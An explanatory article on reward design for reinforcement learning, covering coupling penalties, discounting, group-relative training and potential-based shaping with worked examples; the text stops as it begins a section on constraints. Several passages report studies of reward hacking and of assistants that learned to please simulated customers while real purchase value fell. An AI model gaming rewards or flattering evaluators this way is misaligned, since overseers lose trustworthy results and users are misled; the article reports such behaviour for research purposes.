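# Reward penalties that tie short-term training to long-horizon outcomes

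## What is a coupling penalty?

A coupling penalty is an amount a designer subtracts from a learning system's reward when a measurable long-run result turns out badly. Many of the system's rewards, such as a point for closing a support ticket or typing a command correctly, arrive soon after the behaviour that earns them, but the result the designer wants usually comes later. The penalty reduces the benefit of an early reward if earning it harms the later result.

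"Coupling penalty" describes a family of reward designs that researchers have developed under other names, mostly in robotics and language model training. The phrase is not a settled technical term.

### Agents, rewards and horizons

These designs belong to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction for newcomers, describes it as the study of agents and how they learn by trial and error. An agent is anything that takes actions, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model that can run commands on a computer. At each step it observes something about its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number. The rule it uses to choose its next action is its policy. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. One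 complete run, such as a single game or a single attempt to fix a bug, is an episode (also a "trajectory" or "rollout").

The agent learns to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward that lies k steps ahead by γ^k, so that

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

OpenAI gives an intuitive reason for discounting rewards (cash now is better than cash later) and a mathematical one, which is that an endless sum of rewards may not converge without it. The discount factor γ also sets the horizon, which is how many steps ahead a reward can be and still influence what the agent learns. A reward fifty steps away keeps about 60% of its value at γ = 0.99, but only about 0.5% at γ = 0.9.

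When γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so training can produce only a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This is harmless if each action affects only its own reward, but it causes problems when an action with a high immediate reward reduces later rewards.

### The general form

Short-term reward is reward that arrives at or near the step that earns it. A long-horizon proxy is a measurable quantity that stands for the distant result: whether the agent finished the task, whether it kept to its plan, whether the user was still satisfied a week later. A coupling penalty joins them in one expression:

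R = short-term reward − λ × (badness of the long-horizon proxy)

The coupling weight λ sets how much short-term reward the penalty subtracts for each unit of badness. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) used the same formula, written r − λc, and called it the "penalized reward". In their robot experiments, r rewarded the robot for doing the task and c was the torque it applied to its motors, which they wanted to keep low so that the motors would last.

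*SyncPlan* (2026), a more recent example, uses penalties of different sizes. It trains language models to write coordinated plans and rewards progress through a plan whatever the final outcome. It subtracts 1.0 if the plan ends in deadlock and 0.3 for a semantic failure. A plan that runs out of time gets no fixed penalty but misses the bonus for success. The relative sizes reflect the designers' judgement of how bad each outcome is, and training builds that judgement into the policy.

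A coupling term is any part of a reward that makes the value of short-term reward depend on a long-horizon proxy. Not all coupling terms subtract from the reward, and they go by many names. The broadest are "reward shaping" and "auxiliary rewards", which cover any addition to the base reward that speeds up learning or steers behaviour. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each addition also gives the policy something new to exploit. In "potential-based shaping", a special case, the addition is the discounted change in a score for the agent's situation. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) gives it as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the score and s and s′ are the situations before and after the step. An addition of this form leaves the best policy unchanged.

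In work on constraints, where the designer sets a limit that the policy must respect, λ is called a "penalty coefficient" or "Lagrange multiplier". *CSPO* (2026) uses "penalty methods" for techniques that move such a limit into the reward. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "gated reward accumulation" for a scheme that gives short-term reward only once the long-term reward passes a threshold. Multiplying rewards has a similar effect. *InftyThink+* (2026) multiplies a reward for solving the problem by a reward for doing so efficiently, so a wrong answer gets no reward for efficiency. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other products and conditional rewards of this sort. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (2025) gives an agent separate local policies for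 the parts of a job, and uses a "global episode-length penalty" on total length to keep each policy from minimising its own duration to the detriment of the whole job.

The word "coupled" does not reliably identify this kind of penalty. *DC-MRTA* (2022), a robotics paper, uses "coupled rewards" to score the assignment of tasks to robots by the time a robot then needs to reach its task. These rewards link two levels of a control system rather than protect a long-run result against a short-run one.

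### A worked example

Suppose a company trains an automated support agent and rewards it for closing tickets. A shallow fix earns a reward of 1.0, while a thorough fix takes longer and earns 0.7. Customers reopen 60% of the tickets that got the shallow fix and 10% of those that got the thorough one. The reward doesn't depend on whether tickets are reopened, so training favors the shallow fix.

Now the company subtracts λ for every reopened ticket. The expected reward per ticket becomes

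shallow fix: 1.0 − 0.6λ

thorough fix: 0.7 − 0.1λ

The thorough fix is better when 0.7 − 0.1λ > 1.0 − 0.6λ. Collecting terms gives 0.5λ > 0.3, so the threshold is λ = 0.6.

| λ | Shallow fix | Thorough fix | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | shallow |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.67 | shallow |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.64 | tie |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | thorough |
| 2 | −0.20 | 0.50 | thorough |
| 8 | −3.80 | −0.10 | neither |

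The threshold is the gap in short-term reward (0.3) divided by the gap in reopening rates (0.5), so it depends on how well the proxy separates good work from bad. Suppose half of the customers with a failed fix give up instead of reopening the ticket. The measured rates drop to 30% and 5%, the gap between them halves, and the threshold doubles to 1.2. A company that had set λ = 1 based on the old figures would now be training its agent to prefer the shallow fix. The only visible change would be a fall in reopened tickets, which would look like an improvement.

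λ also has an upper limit. Above 7, even the thorough fix has a negative expected reward, so an agent that can leave tickets alone without penalty does best by closing none. *RLVP* (2026) reports an experiment with an extreme case, in which agents trained on a penalty alone, with no reward for the outcome, ended every run with zero task success. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) states that any auxiliary term needs calibration, because too large a weight displaces the main objective. The usable range in the ticket example is wide, from 0.6 to 7, but a designer who doesn't know the reopening rates in advance can't count on a range that wide.

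Businesses already write contracts that tie payment to later results. Zendesk, which sells customer-support software, charges for an automated resolution only if the customer does not reopen the query within three days, according to CMOtech Asia. This rule sets a vendor's price rather than a training reward, and it works as a gate because the whole payment depends on the later result. Applied to the two fixes, it would give 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.40 for the shallow one and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for the thorough one.

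### Three meanings of "short-term"

Researchers complain of short-term optimisation in at least three situations, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the others.

Heavy discounting is the textbook case. The reward includes the distant result, but γ shrinks it until it hardly matters. Discounting can also weaken a coupling penalty. If customers reopen their tickets twenty steps after the agent closes them and γ is 0.9, the penalty shrinks to 12% of its original size, so λ must exceed about 4.9 instead of 0.6. With γ at 0.99, the threshold is about 0.73. The obvious fix here is to raise γ or apply the penalty at the step that caused it.

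Raising γ does not help when the agent can collect easy rewards at every step but rarely gets the reward for the outcome. Sun and colleagues trained a language model to repair software. It received 10 points for a repair that passed the tests, lost 2 if it never submitted anything, and received 0.1 for each correctly formatted step. At the start of training, the model solved 0.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repairs. At that rate, the 10 points add an average of 0.02 per attempt, a fifth of the reward for one correctly formatted step, and twenty such steps would cancel the penalty for never submitting. Even an agent that weighs all rewards equally, no matter how delayed, would gain more from the formatting. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that bonuses repeated at every step can also give the agent a reason to delay finishing.

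Longer tasks make this imbalance worse because the outcome reward becomes rarer. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) includes an exercise where a model must solve n separate arithmetic puzzles and gets the outcome reward only if all n are right. A model that solves each puzzle 80% of the time would earn that reward in about 11% of attempts with ten puzzles, and in roughly one attempt in 800 with thirty. Designers add intermediate rewards for this reason. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a spectrum from dense rewards through semi-sparse ones to a reward for success alone, as well as an option that moves from dense to sparse during training.

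An evaluator who judges too early creates a different problem, because the distant result never enters the reward. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings that a simulated customer gave at the end of the conversation, before the customer found out whether the purchase was any good. Satisfaction rose steadily during training while the real value of the purchases to the customer fell. No discount factor can correct this, because there is no later reward to weigh. Someone has to measure or simulate the outcome before the evaluator gives a rating.

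Early judgements can mislead even when nobody is trying to please the judge. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) had automated judges score individual actions in household tasks, first with only the immediate feedback and then with increasing amounts of what followed. In one task, an agent had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, but it put the mug away cold before correcting itself. With only immediate feedback, the judge gave the premature placement 0.90 and opening the microwave 0.18. After seeing the whole run, it gave opening the microwave 0.76. A reward based on the early scores would have taught the agent to skip the heating.

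### Delaying takeover and preventing it

Short-term takeover happens when short-term reward rises during training while the long-horizon outcome stalls or falls. A coupling term may delay takeover or prevent it, and these are separate claims to test. The term delays takeover if it happens later in training than it would without the term, and prevents it if training no longer settles on the greedy policy.

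In the ticket example, a penalty can slow the shift toward shallow fixes without preventing it. At λ = 0.5, just below the threshold, the shallow fix is worth 0.70 and the thorough fix 0.65, so the shallow fix's lead has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.05. Simple gradient training shifts a policy between two options at a speed proportional to the lead, so the agent would need about six times as many training steps to settle on the shallow fix, but it would still get there. An experimenter who stopped early would see an agent that still did a fair share of thorough work and might conclude that the penalty had succeeded. At λ = 0.7, the thorough fix is worth more, and further training makes the agent more thorough.

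Measuring delay requires defining when takeover occurs. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, do this for the closely related problem of reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. They define its onset as the first training step at which at least half of the agent's attempts are hacks. Without any coupling penalty, they found ways to order the training problems that made training run 96.6% longer before onset. Onset also varied between repeated runs of the same set-up, so a single run per design is weak evidence of delay. If a run never reaches the threshold, they record its last step as the onset. This is sensible for forecasting, but it doesn't distinguish a run in which hacking would have taken over one step later from a run in which it never would.

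*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties for exploits as they appear during training in clinical counselling and creative writing. These penalties target particular exploits rather than a bad long-run result, so they are related to coupling penalties but are not examples of them. The method kept training useful for longer, but according to the paper it cannot stop hacking before it first occurs.

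The simplest way to check whether an intervention prevents reward hacking or only delays it is to train for longer. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), easier coding problems led to less hacking after 400 steps, but the models might just have been learning to hack more slowly. The experimenters therefore extended all of those runs to 800 steps. Hacking rates barely changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. This is good evidence that hacking had settled at a lower level, at least up to 800 steps.

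## Why do short-term rewards take over during training?

### Discounting

A discount factor of 0.99 gives an agent an effective horizon of about 100 steps. This is the sum of the weights on all future rewards: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) credits the idea of an effective horizon to Kearns and Singh (2002).

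At γ = 0.99, the weight on a reward falls gradually with its distance, to 37% at 100 steps and about 5% at 300. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more exactly, as the number of steps that cover all but a small fraction ε of the total weight. For a constant γ, this is the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is 299 steps for ε = 5% and 459 steps for ε = 1%.

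With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 300 steps away keeps 4.9% of its weight. An agent choosing between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 20 in 300 steps therefore does best to take the 1, because the later reward is worth 20 × 0.049 = 0.98. At γ = 0.999, the later reward keeps 74% of its weight and is worth 14.8, so the agent does better to wait.

Language model training mostly avoids this problem. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ = 1, which is safe because every response ends, so the sum of rewards stays finite. A lower value would shrink the final reward for long responses. With γ = 0.99 applied to each token (a word or piece of a word), the reward for a correct answer would fall to 37% of its full value after 100 tokens and 0.7% after 500.

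In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), when the researchers lowered the discount factor on the reward for correct answers, an 8-billion-parameter model switched between approaches more often and quickly gave up on any that did not seem to lead straight to a correct answer. A penalty for repetition, however, worked best with a low discount factor, which concentrated the penalty on the repeated tokens. The researchers eventually gave each reward its own discount factor. A coupling penalty for one identifiable mistake could likewise use a low discount factor.

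### Rare outcomes

With γ = 1, a distant reward keeps its full weight, but the agent may earn it too rarely to learn from it. Training uses a sample of attempts to estimate which changes to the network would raise the reward. This estimate, the policy gradient, is noisy. Its signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the average estimate divided by the standard deviation of the estimates.

In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues work out how this ratio changes with the length of a task. As in the puzzle exercise from the previous section, the agent must complete all n subtasks to earn the reward, so if it completes each with probability p, it succeeds with probability pⁿ. Failed attempts earn nothing and add nothing to the estimate, so the average signal shrinks like pⁿ. The standard deviation of a rare event shrinks only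 like its square root, p^(n/2). Dividing one by the other leaves

signal-to-noise ratio ∝ p^(n/2)

For p = 0.8, this is 0.107 at n = 20 and 0.0115 at n = 40. The constant in front depends on the task, so the comparison matters more than either number. Doubling the length from 20 to 40 makes the signal about 9.3 times weaker. Averaging over N attempts improves the ratio by a factor of √N, so the longer task needs about 87 times as many attempts to give an equally clear signal.

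For rewards on individual subtasks, the ratio instead grows like √n if the subtasks are independent and each step gets credit only for its own result. Going from 20 subtasks to 40 then makes the step-level signal 1.4 times stronger and the outcome signal 9.3 times weaker. When the step-level reward measures something other than progress, such as formatting, training pushes the policy much more clearly toward formatting than toward finishing the task.

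The calculation assumes that subtasks succeed independently and with equal probability. An agent whose mistakes cluster in a few bad attempts would complete the whole task with probability higher than pⁿ, so its outcome signal would weaken more slowly.

### Progressive point matching

Fu and colleagues propose rewarding partial progress without changing which policy is best. Their method needs one reference solution per problem. A language model lists the intermediate results in that solution, called reasoning points, ending with the final answer. During training, they split each attempt into segments and reward each segment for the number of new points it reaches.

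Scoring an attempt by how many points of a reference solution it reaches could reward a failed attempt more than a correct one. Suppose the reference has ten points. A correct attempt that takes a different route might reach only three of the intermediate points plus the answer and earn 4, while a failed attempt that follows the reference to the last step earns 9. The method avoids this with a rule called "shortcutting", which gives an attempt credit for each point it reaches and everything that led up to it, so reaching the answer earns all ten.

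This partial-credit reward provably has the same best policies as the outcome reward, as long as some policy reaches the answer almost every time. Without such a policy, the two rewards can disagree. For example, a model might at best be able to either solve the problem half the time and reach nothing otherwise, or reach nine points every time but never the answer. If a full solution earns 10, the expected rewards are 5 and 9, so the policy that never solves the problem gets the higher reward.

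The researchers tested the method on the arithmetic puzzles described earlier and on a chain of matrix operations in which each step depends on the one before. In both, its advantage over outcome-only training grew with the number of subtasks, though more slowly for the matrices, as their theory predicts. They also used GSM-Infinite, which generates mathematical word problems of adjustable length. Here n is the length of the shortest chain from the given facts to the answer, and an automated judge counted the points each attempt reached. These are the success rates after equal amounts of training:

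| Reward | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Partial credit, whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Partial credit, each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

At n = 8, segment-level credit did slightly worse than the outcome reward alone. At n = 24 it did about twice as well, although the model still failed four problems in five. The segment-level runs also used the outcome reward, and without it success at n = 24 fell to 6.3%. On ordinary mathematics problems, the method helped only a little. It scored 45.9% on held-out problems, against 44.1% for outcome-only training, and did worse on the AIME 2025 competition (53.5% against 56.0%).

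The method's largest effect was on how much of the data could be used for training. On problems that the starting model almost never solved, about 95% of attempts were usable, compared with about 0.2% under the outcome reward. However, when later allowed 16,000 tokens, models trained on these problems with a limit of about 8,000 did worse than models trained with a limit of 4,000. The 8,000-token models had learned to guess an answer and stop early, and the researchers suspect that pressure to finish within the limit caused this. Under the 4,000-token limit, the model never finished a problem successfully, so it was rewarded only for progress and gained nothing by guessing.

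### Group-relative training

Much language model training now uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Older methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect, and compare each attempt with the prediction. GRPO drops the critic. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, often 8 or 16, and each attempt receives a total reward R. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, a study of language model agents that act over several turns, give the formula for an attempt's score, called its advantage:

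advantage = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes every token more likely in attempts with a positive advantage and less likely in attempts with a negative one. Each update can change these probabilities only by a limited amount. If one attempt in eight succeeds and gets a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the successful attempt has an advantage of +2.65 and each failed attempt has an advantage of −0.38. A careless step in the successful attempt gets the same +2.65 as the step that solved the problem.

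If all the attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. Such groups are common on long tasks. If each step succeeds independently with probability p = 0.8 and each group has 16 attempts, all the attempts fail in 83% of groups on tasks with n = 20 steps and in 99.8% on tasks with n = 40.

Adding a short-term reward changes what happens in these groups. Write the total reward as R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome reward, Φ is the short-term reward and β is its weight. An attempt's distance from the group mean is the distance of its outcome plus β times the distance of its short-term reward. Squaring this and averaging over the group gives the decomposition that Li and Shi use in *RLVP*:

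Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(O, Φ)

When every attempt in a group fails, the outcome O is the same for all of them, so its variance and its covariance with the short-term reward Φ are both zero. This leaves Var(R) = β²Var(Φ), which means only the short-term reward can change the policy.

Take four failed attempts at a software repair. Each earns 0.1 per correctly formatted step and loses 2 for failing.

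| Attempt | Formatted steps | Penalty for failure | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | −1.7 | +1.41 |
| B | 2 | −2 | −1.8 | 0 |
| C | 2 | −2 | −1.8 | 0 |
| D | 1 | −2 | −1.9 | −1.41 |

The penalty has no effect on the advantages, whatever its size, because subtracting the mean removes anything all the attempts share. So a coupling penalty that depends only on final failure can't help in a group where every attempt fails.

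Reducing the weight on formatting does not help either. If each formatted step earned 0.001 instead of 0.1, the differences between the attempts would be a hundred times smaller, but so would the standard deviation, and the advantages would again be +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Dividing by the standard deviation puts every group on the same scale, so a group that differs only in formatting pushes the policy about as hard as one that contains a real success. Some variants of GRPO, including the one Fu and colleagues used, leave out the division. Restoring it cut their success rate at n = 24 from 19.1% to 7.1%. Without the division, a smaller β makes the push smaller, but in an all-fail group the push still comes entirely from the short-term reward.

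One success is enough to change the direction of a group's update. If a repair earns 10 and one attempt in eight succeeds, the outcome contributes 10.9 to the variance of the group's rewards, while formatting that varied as much as in the table would contribute 0.005. Whether short-term reward takes over under GRPO therefore depends heavily on how often a group contains both successes and failures. The outcome contributes no variance when every attempt succeeds, just as when every attempt fails, so short-term reward can also reshape a policy that has already mastered its task.

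The two rewards conflict when the covariance term is negative, meaning that attempts that score well on Φ tend to fail. A designer could watch for this in the training logs, but only in mixed groups, because the covariance is zero on a task that the agent never solves, however harmful the short-term behaviour is.

Li and Shi use the decomposition to argue for adding a second reward, because the policy learned nothing from about 16 of every 40 updates in their outcome-only theorem-proving runs. The algebra is the same whether Φ measures real progress or neat formatting, so the benefit depends on choosing a Φ that leads toward the outcome.

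### The echo trap

Training can also narrow a policy until its attempts barely differ. In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues trained small language models on several tasks, including three simple games. In Bandit, the player chooses once between two options with uncertain payoffs. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes but cannot pull them back, and in Frozen Lake, the player crosses a slippery grid. The researchers set γ = 1, so later rewards were not discounted.

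Performance often improved and then collapsed. Early attempts at Bandit contained varied reasoning about what the options meant and how much reward they might give, while later ones repeated the same phrases. The researchers call this the "echo trap". Training reinforces a pattern that earned reward, so the policy produces more of it and fewer alternatives, and the next round of training uses those attempts. In Sokoban, the model's written reasoning shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps.

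The spread of rewards usually fell before performance did. In one PPO run on Frozen Lake, the spread dropped sharply around step 40, and the average reward collapsed around step 90. Using a critic delayed the collapse in Bandit and Sokoban, but the reasoning still deteriorated.

Neglect of later rewards explains only part of this. Bandit lasts a single turn, so it has no later reward to neglect, and the policy settled too early on what had already worked. For the longer games, the researchers presume that a sparse, delayed reward often doesn't distinguish sound reasoning from lucky trial and error. They found incoherent reasoning that still earned high rewards, which fits this explanation, but they did not test it directly.

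One remedy was to train only on the starting positions where the agent's rewards varied most. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the top 75% delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140. With the top 50%, the runs showed no collapse, but the main runs lasted only 100 to 200 rounds, so a later collapse remains possible.

*RAGEN-2*, a follow-up by Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), identifies a version that is harder to notice. In "template collapse", the model words its reasoning differently from one attempt to the next but reasons in much the same way whatever the task. Entropy, the usual measure of variety, can stay high throughout. The paper attributes this partly to two terms that designers commonly add to training, one to keep the policy close to its starting point and the other to keep its outputs varied. Both terms affect the policy equally strongly on every task. The effect of the task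 reward is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards within a group of attempts (this bound applies when, unlike in GRPO, advantages aren't divided by that standard deviation). When attempts earn nearly equal rewards, the two added terms therefore affect the policy more than the task reward does.

To test this, the researchers sorted groups by reward variance and trained four models, each on a different quarter of the groups. Performance fell steadily from the highest-variance quarter to the lowest. Filtering out low-variance groups raised the best success rate on Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9% with PPO. With GRPO, filtering helped on Sokoban but lowered performance on Frozen Lake by three percentage points. The benefit also disappeared when they made Frozen Lake highly random, because differences in reward then mostly reflected luck.

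Filtering by the variance of total reward would not remove the software-repair group in the table above, because formatting alone makes its rewards vary. A designer who adds short-term rewards would need to filter by the variance of the outcome instead.

### How researchers train long-horizon agents now

Much of the research on training agents for long tasks now tries to address the weakness of outcome-only rewards. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on long-horizon language model agents. It places 130 of them under reinforcement learning, where the main concern is credit assignment, which means working out which steps deserve credit for a final result. Another 37 are about supervising individual steps, mostly through process reward models, which score each step as the agent takes it. Chen and colleagues suggest that credit assignment attracts more work because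 redistributing an existing reward is easier than designing a new one.

Step-level scores are expensive to collect from people. One influential process reward model for mathematics needed 800,000 human labels, and most later work tries to produce similarly detailed scores automatically. No single method has proved best. In one comparison that the survey covers, smaller models did better with rewards introduced in stages and with extra exploration, while larger ones learned faster from simple dense rewards. A reward scheme that keeps short-term rewards from taking over in a small model may therefore need retuning for a large one.

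The counts measure research activity rather than success. One person sorted the papers, mostly using automatic rules, and Chen and colleagues estimate that about one in twenty does not belong in the collection. They also warn that researchers may train and evaluate agents using the same assumptions about what counts as progress. An agent could then score well in both training and evaluation without becoming more reliable.

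### Learning failures and specification failures

Short-term rewards can take over because of a learning failure or a specification failure. In a learning failure, the reward is right, but the signal from the distant outcome is too weak for the agent to learn from. In a specification failure, the reward itself favours the short-term action, so even a perfect learner would choose it.

When an agent favors short-term reward, a designer can often tell whether the reward or the learning is at fault by scoring two attempts with the discount factor γ, weights and limits used in training. One attempt does the long task well, and the other only collects short-term reward. If the good attempt scores lower, the fault is in the reward. If it scores higher but the agent does not learn to produce it, the learning has failed.

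The software-repair agent from the previous section had a learning failure, because its reward favoured successful repairs but the agent almost never produced one. The shopping assistants had a specification failure, because their reward left out the real value of the purchases. Heavy discounting is also a specification failure when the designer cares about the distant result at full value, although it can look like a weak signal. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 20 in 300 steps has a discounted value of about 0.98, so taking 1 now is the best policy for the return the agent maximises.

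The useful remedies for a learning failure strengthen the signal through more attempts per task, easier tasks at the start, filtering, or partial credit. A larger penalty for failing has no effect while every attempt in a group fails. To fix a specification failure, the designer has to change the reward or the discount factor, or measure the outcome later. More attempts would only give the agent a clearer estimate of the wrong objective and could make short-term rewards take over sooner.

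Partial credit can fix a learning failure but introduce a specification failure. In the ten-point example, without the shortcut rule, a failed attempt would earn 9 points and a correct one would earn 4. An agent that learned well from that reward would follow the reference solution and never reach the answer.

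## Which forms of coupling change what the best policy is?

Fixing a specification failure requires changing which policy earns the highest return. Some coupling terms can't do this, and only help the agent find the policy that already earns the most under the existing reward. The ticket example is small enough to calculate the exact effect of each form of coupling. In it, customers reopen 60% of tickets after a shallow fix (reward 1.0) and 10% after a thorough one (reward 0.7).

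### Additive penalties

In the ticket example, an additive penalty works for λ between 0.6 and 7. A designer who doesn't know such limits can still be sure that raising λ never makes the best policy worse on the proxy.

The proof takes two lines. Let one policy be best at a weight λ₁ and another be best at a larger weight λ₂. Write R₁ and R₂ for their expected short-term rewards, and C₁ and C₂ for their expected badness on the proxy. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own weight, so

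R₁ − λ₁C₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁C₂

R₂ − λ₂C₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂C₁

Adding these inequalities and cancelling gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0, so C₂ can't be larger than C₁. This result applies only to the measured proxy, and a larger λ could reduce reopened tickets by favouring fixes that make customers give up. It also applies only to the best policy, which training may not reach.

As λ rises, the best policy changes in jumps, and it can skip a compromise that the designer wanted. Suppose the agent can also make a medium fix, which earns 0.8 and leads customers to reopen 40% of tickets. It beats the shallow fix only if λ is above 1 and beats the thorough fix only if λ is below 0.33, so no penalty makes it best. This happens because using the shallow fix on 60% of tickets and the thorough fix on the rest would give the same reopening rate and a higher average reward, 0.88. If the medium fix earned 0.9 with a reopening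 rate of 30%, it would beat any such mixture and be the best choice for λ between 0.33 and 1.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the best policy alone. The designer gives every situation s a score Φ(s), called its potential, such as the number of tests that a half-finished repair already passes. Each step from s to s′ then earns an extra

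F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is harmless, take an episode that passes through the situations s₀, s₁, …, s_N. Discounting multiplies the extra reward at step i by γⁱ, so that step contributes

γⁱ⁺¹Φ(sᵢ₊₁) − γⁱΦ(sᵢ)

The positive part of each step cancels the negative part of the next. When the whole episode is added up, only the two ends survive:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

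The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because the start state is set before it acts. If Φ(s_N) is zero, every policy's expected return from a given start state shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change.

With γ = 1, an agent that leaves a state and returns to it gains no net shaping reward from the trip. Progress rewards without this property can teach an agent to go in circles. One early agent, learning to ride a bicycle to a goal, rode in a loop and collected its progress reward repeatedly. Ng and his co-authors also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the task, any added reward that isn't a difference in potentials may change the best policy. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also safe. Fixing a specification failure requires changing the best policy, so a coupling term meant to do that can't be potential-based shaping.

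Potential-based shaping can change the best policy if final states have nonzero potentials. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives an example in which an agent can finish in either of two states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a potential of 0, the agent gets 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, where γ is the discount factor. Shaping therefore makes the state with no reward the better choice whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the original values of 0 and 100.

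Grześ had earlier suggested setting the final shaping reward to zero rather than the final potential. That doesn't work, because the sum then stops one step sooner and leaves γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁), which still depends on what the agent did. A time limit creates the same problem, since it can end an episode in any state. The designer has to set that state's potential to zero in episodes that end there, but can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

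The harm from failing to set the final potential to zero depends on the discount factor and the length of the episode. At γ = 0.99, discounting reduces that potential to about 0.004% of its value after 1,000 steps, while at γ = 1 it keeps its full value however long the episode is.

In the ticket example, the company might give a potential of 1 to a ticket with a thorough fix and 0 to everything else. With γ = 1, the agent gets 0.7 + 1 when it closes a ticket thoroughly and loses the 1 when the episode ends, so the thorough fix is still worth 0.7 and the shallow one 1.0. If the company forgot to reset the final potential to 0, the thorough fix would be worth 1.7, more than the shallow one, but only because the shaping had become an ordinary bonus. A final potential of −λ for a reopened ticket would reproduce the additive penalty exactly.

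Shaping can help with a learning failure because it moves reward to earlier steps, where the agent can connect it with what it just did. The learner benefits only if it assigns credit to individual steps, for example with a critic. Group-relative training that scores whole attempts gains nothing from shaping, because with γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, shaping lowers every attempt's total by the same Φ(s₀), so the advantages don't change.

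### Gates and products

Rewarding a fix only when the ticket stays closed, as under Zendesk's pricing rule, makes the thorough fix worth more (0.63 against 0.40) and doesn't require the company to choose a weight.

Gating still applies a penalty weight, though. If a fix earns r and customers reopen a share p of the tickets, its gated value is r(1 − p) = r − rp. This is an additive penalty with λ equal to the fix's reward r, which is 1.0 for the shallow fix and 0.7 for the thorough one. Both happen to exceed the threshold of 0.6.

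A gate can still favour the wrong fix. If the thorough fix earned a reward of only 0.4, its gated value would be 0.36, against 0.40 for the shallow fix. An additive penalty could correct this with any λ above 1.2 (and below 4, where leaving the ticket alone becomes better), but a plain gate has no weight to raise. The gate favours the thorough fix when the ratio of its success rate to the shallow fix's is larger than the ratio of the shallow fix's reward to its own. In the original example, those ratios are 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 and 1.0/0.7 = 1.43.

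A gate can also fail because of poor measurement. If half of the customers with a failed fix give up without reporting it, the shallow fix is worth 0.70 and the thorough one 0.665, so the shallow fix is again the best policy.

A gate has an advantage over a large penalty. If the short-term rewards are positive, a gated reward can't fall below zero, so the agent never does better by leaving every ticket untouched.

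If the proxy is a score rather than a yes or no, the designer can multiply the short-term reward by it. For example, the reward for closing a ticket could be multiplied by the customer's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1. This creates the wrong incentive when the short-term reward is negative. An agent with a short-term reward of −1 would score −0.9 if satisfaction were 0.9 and −0.4 if it were 0.4, so it would do better by leaving the customer less satisfied. Adding a constant that keeps the short-term reward positive fixes this, but it also changes how much the proxy affects the final reward.

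Gates over a whole episode are stricter. Suppose the agent handles ten tickets and earns a reward only if all ten stay closed. Ten thorough fixes all hold 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) and earn 2.4 on average. Ten shallow fixes all hold about once in 9,500 attempts and earn 0.001 on average. The gate now favours thorough work far more strongly, but a new agent that still makes shallow fixes will almost never see a reward. If a customer reopens a ticket while the agent is still working on the others, the agent can no longer earn anything in that episode. Under an additive penalty, it would still have a reason to do the remaining tickets well.

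### Constraints with a learned multiplier

Companies often find it easier to name an acceptable failure rate than to set a penalty for each failure. A constraint uses that rate directly. Here the company asks for the policy that earns the highest short-term reward while keeping reopened tickets at or below 20%.

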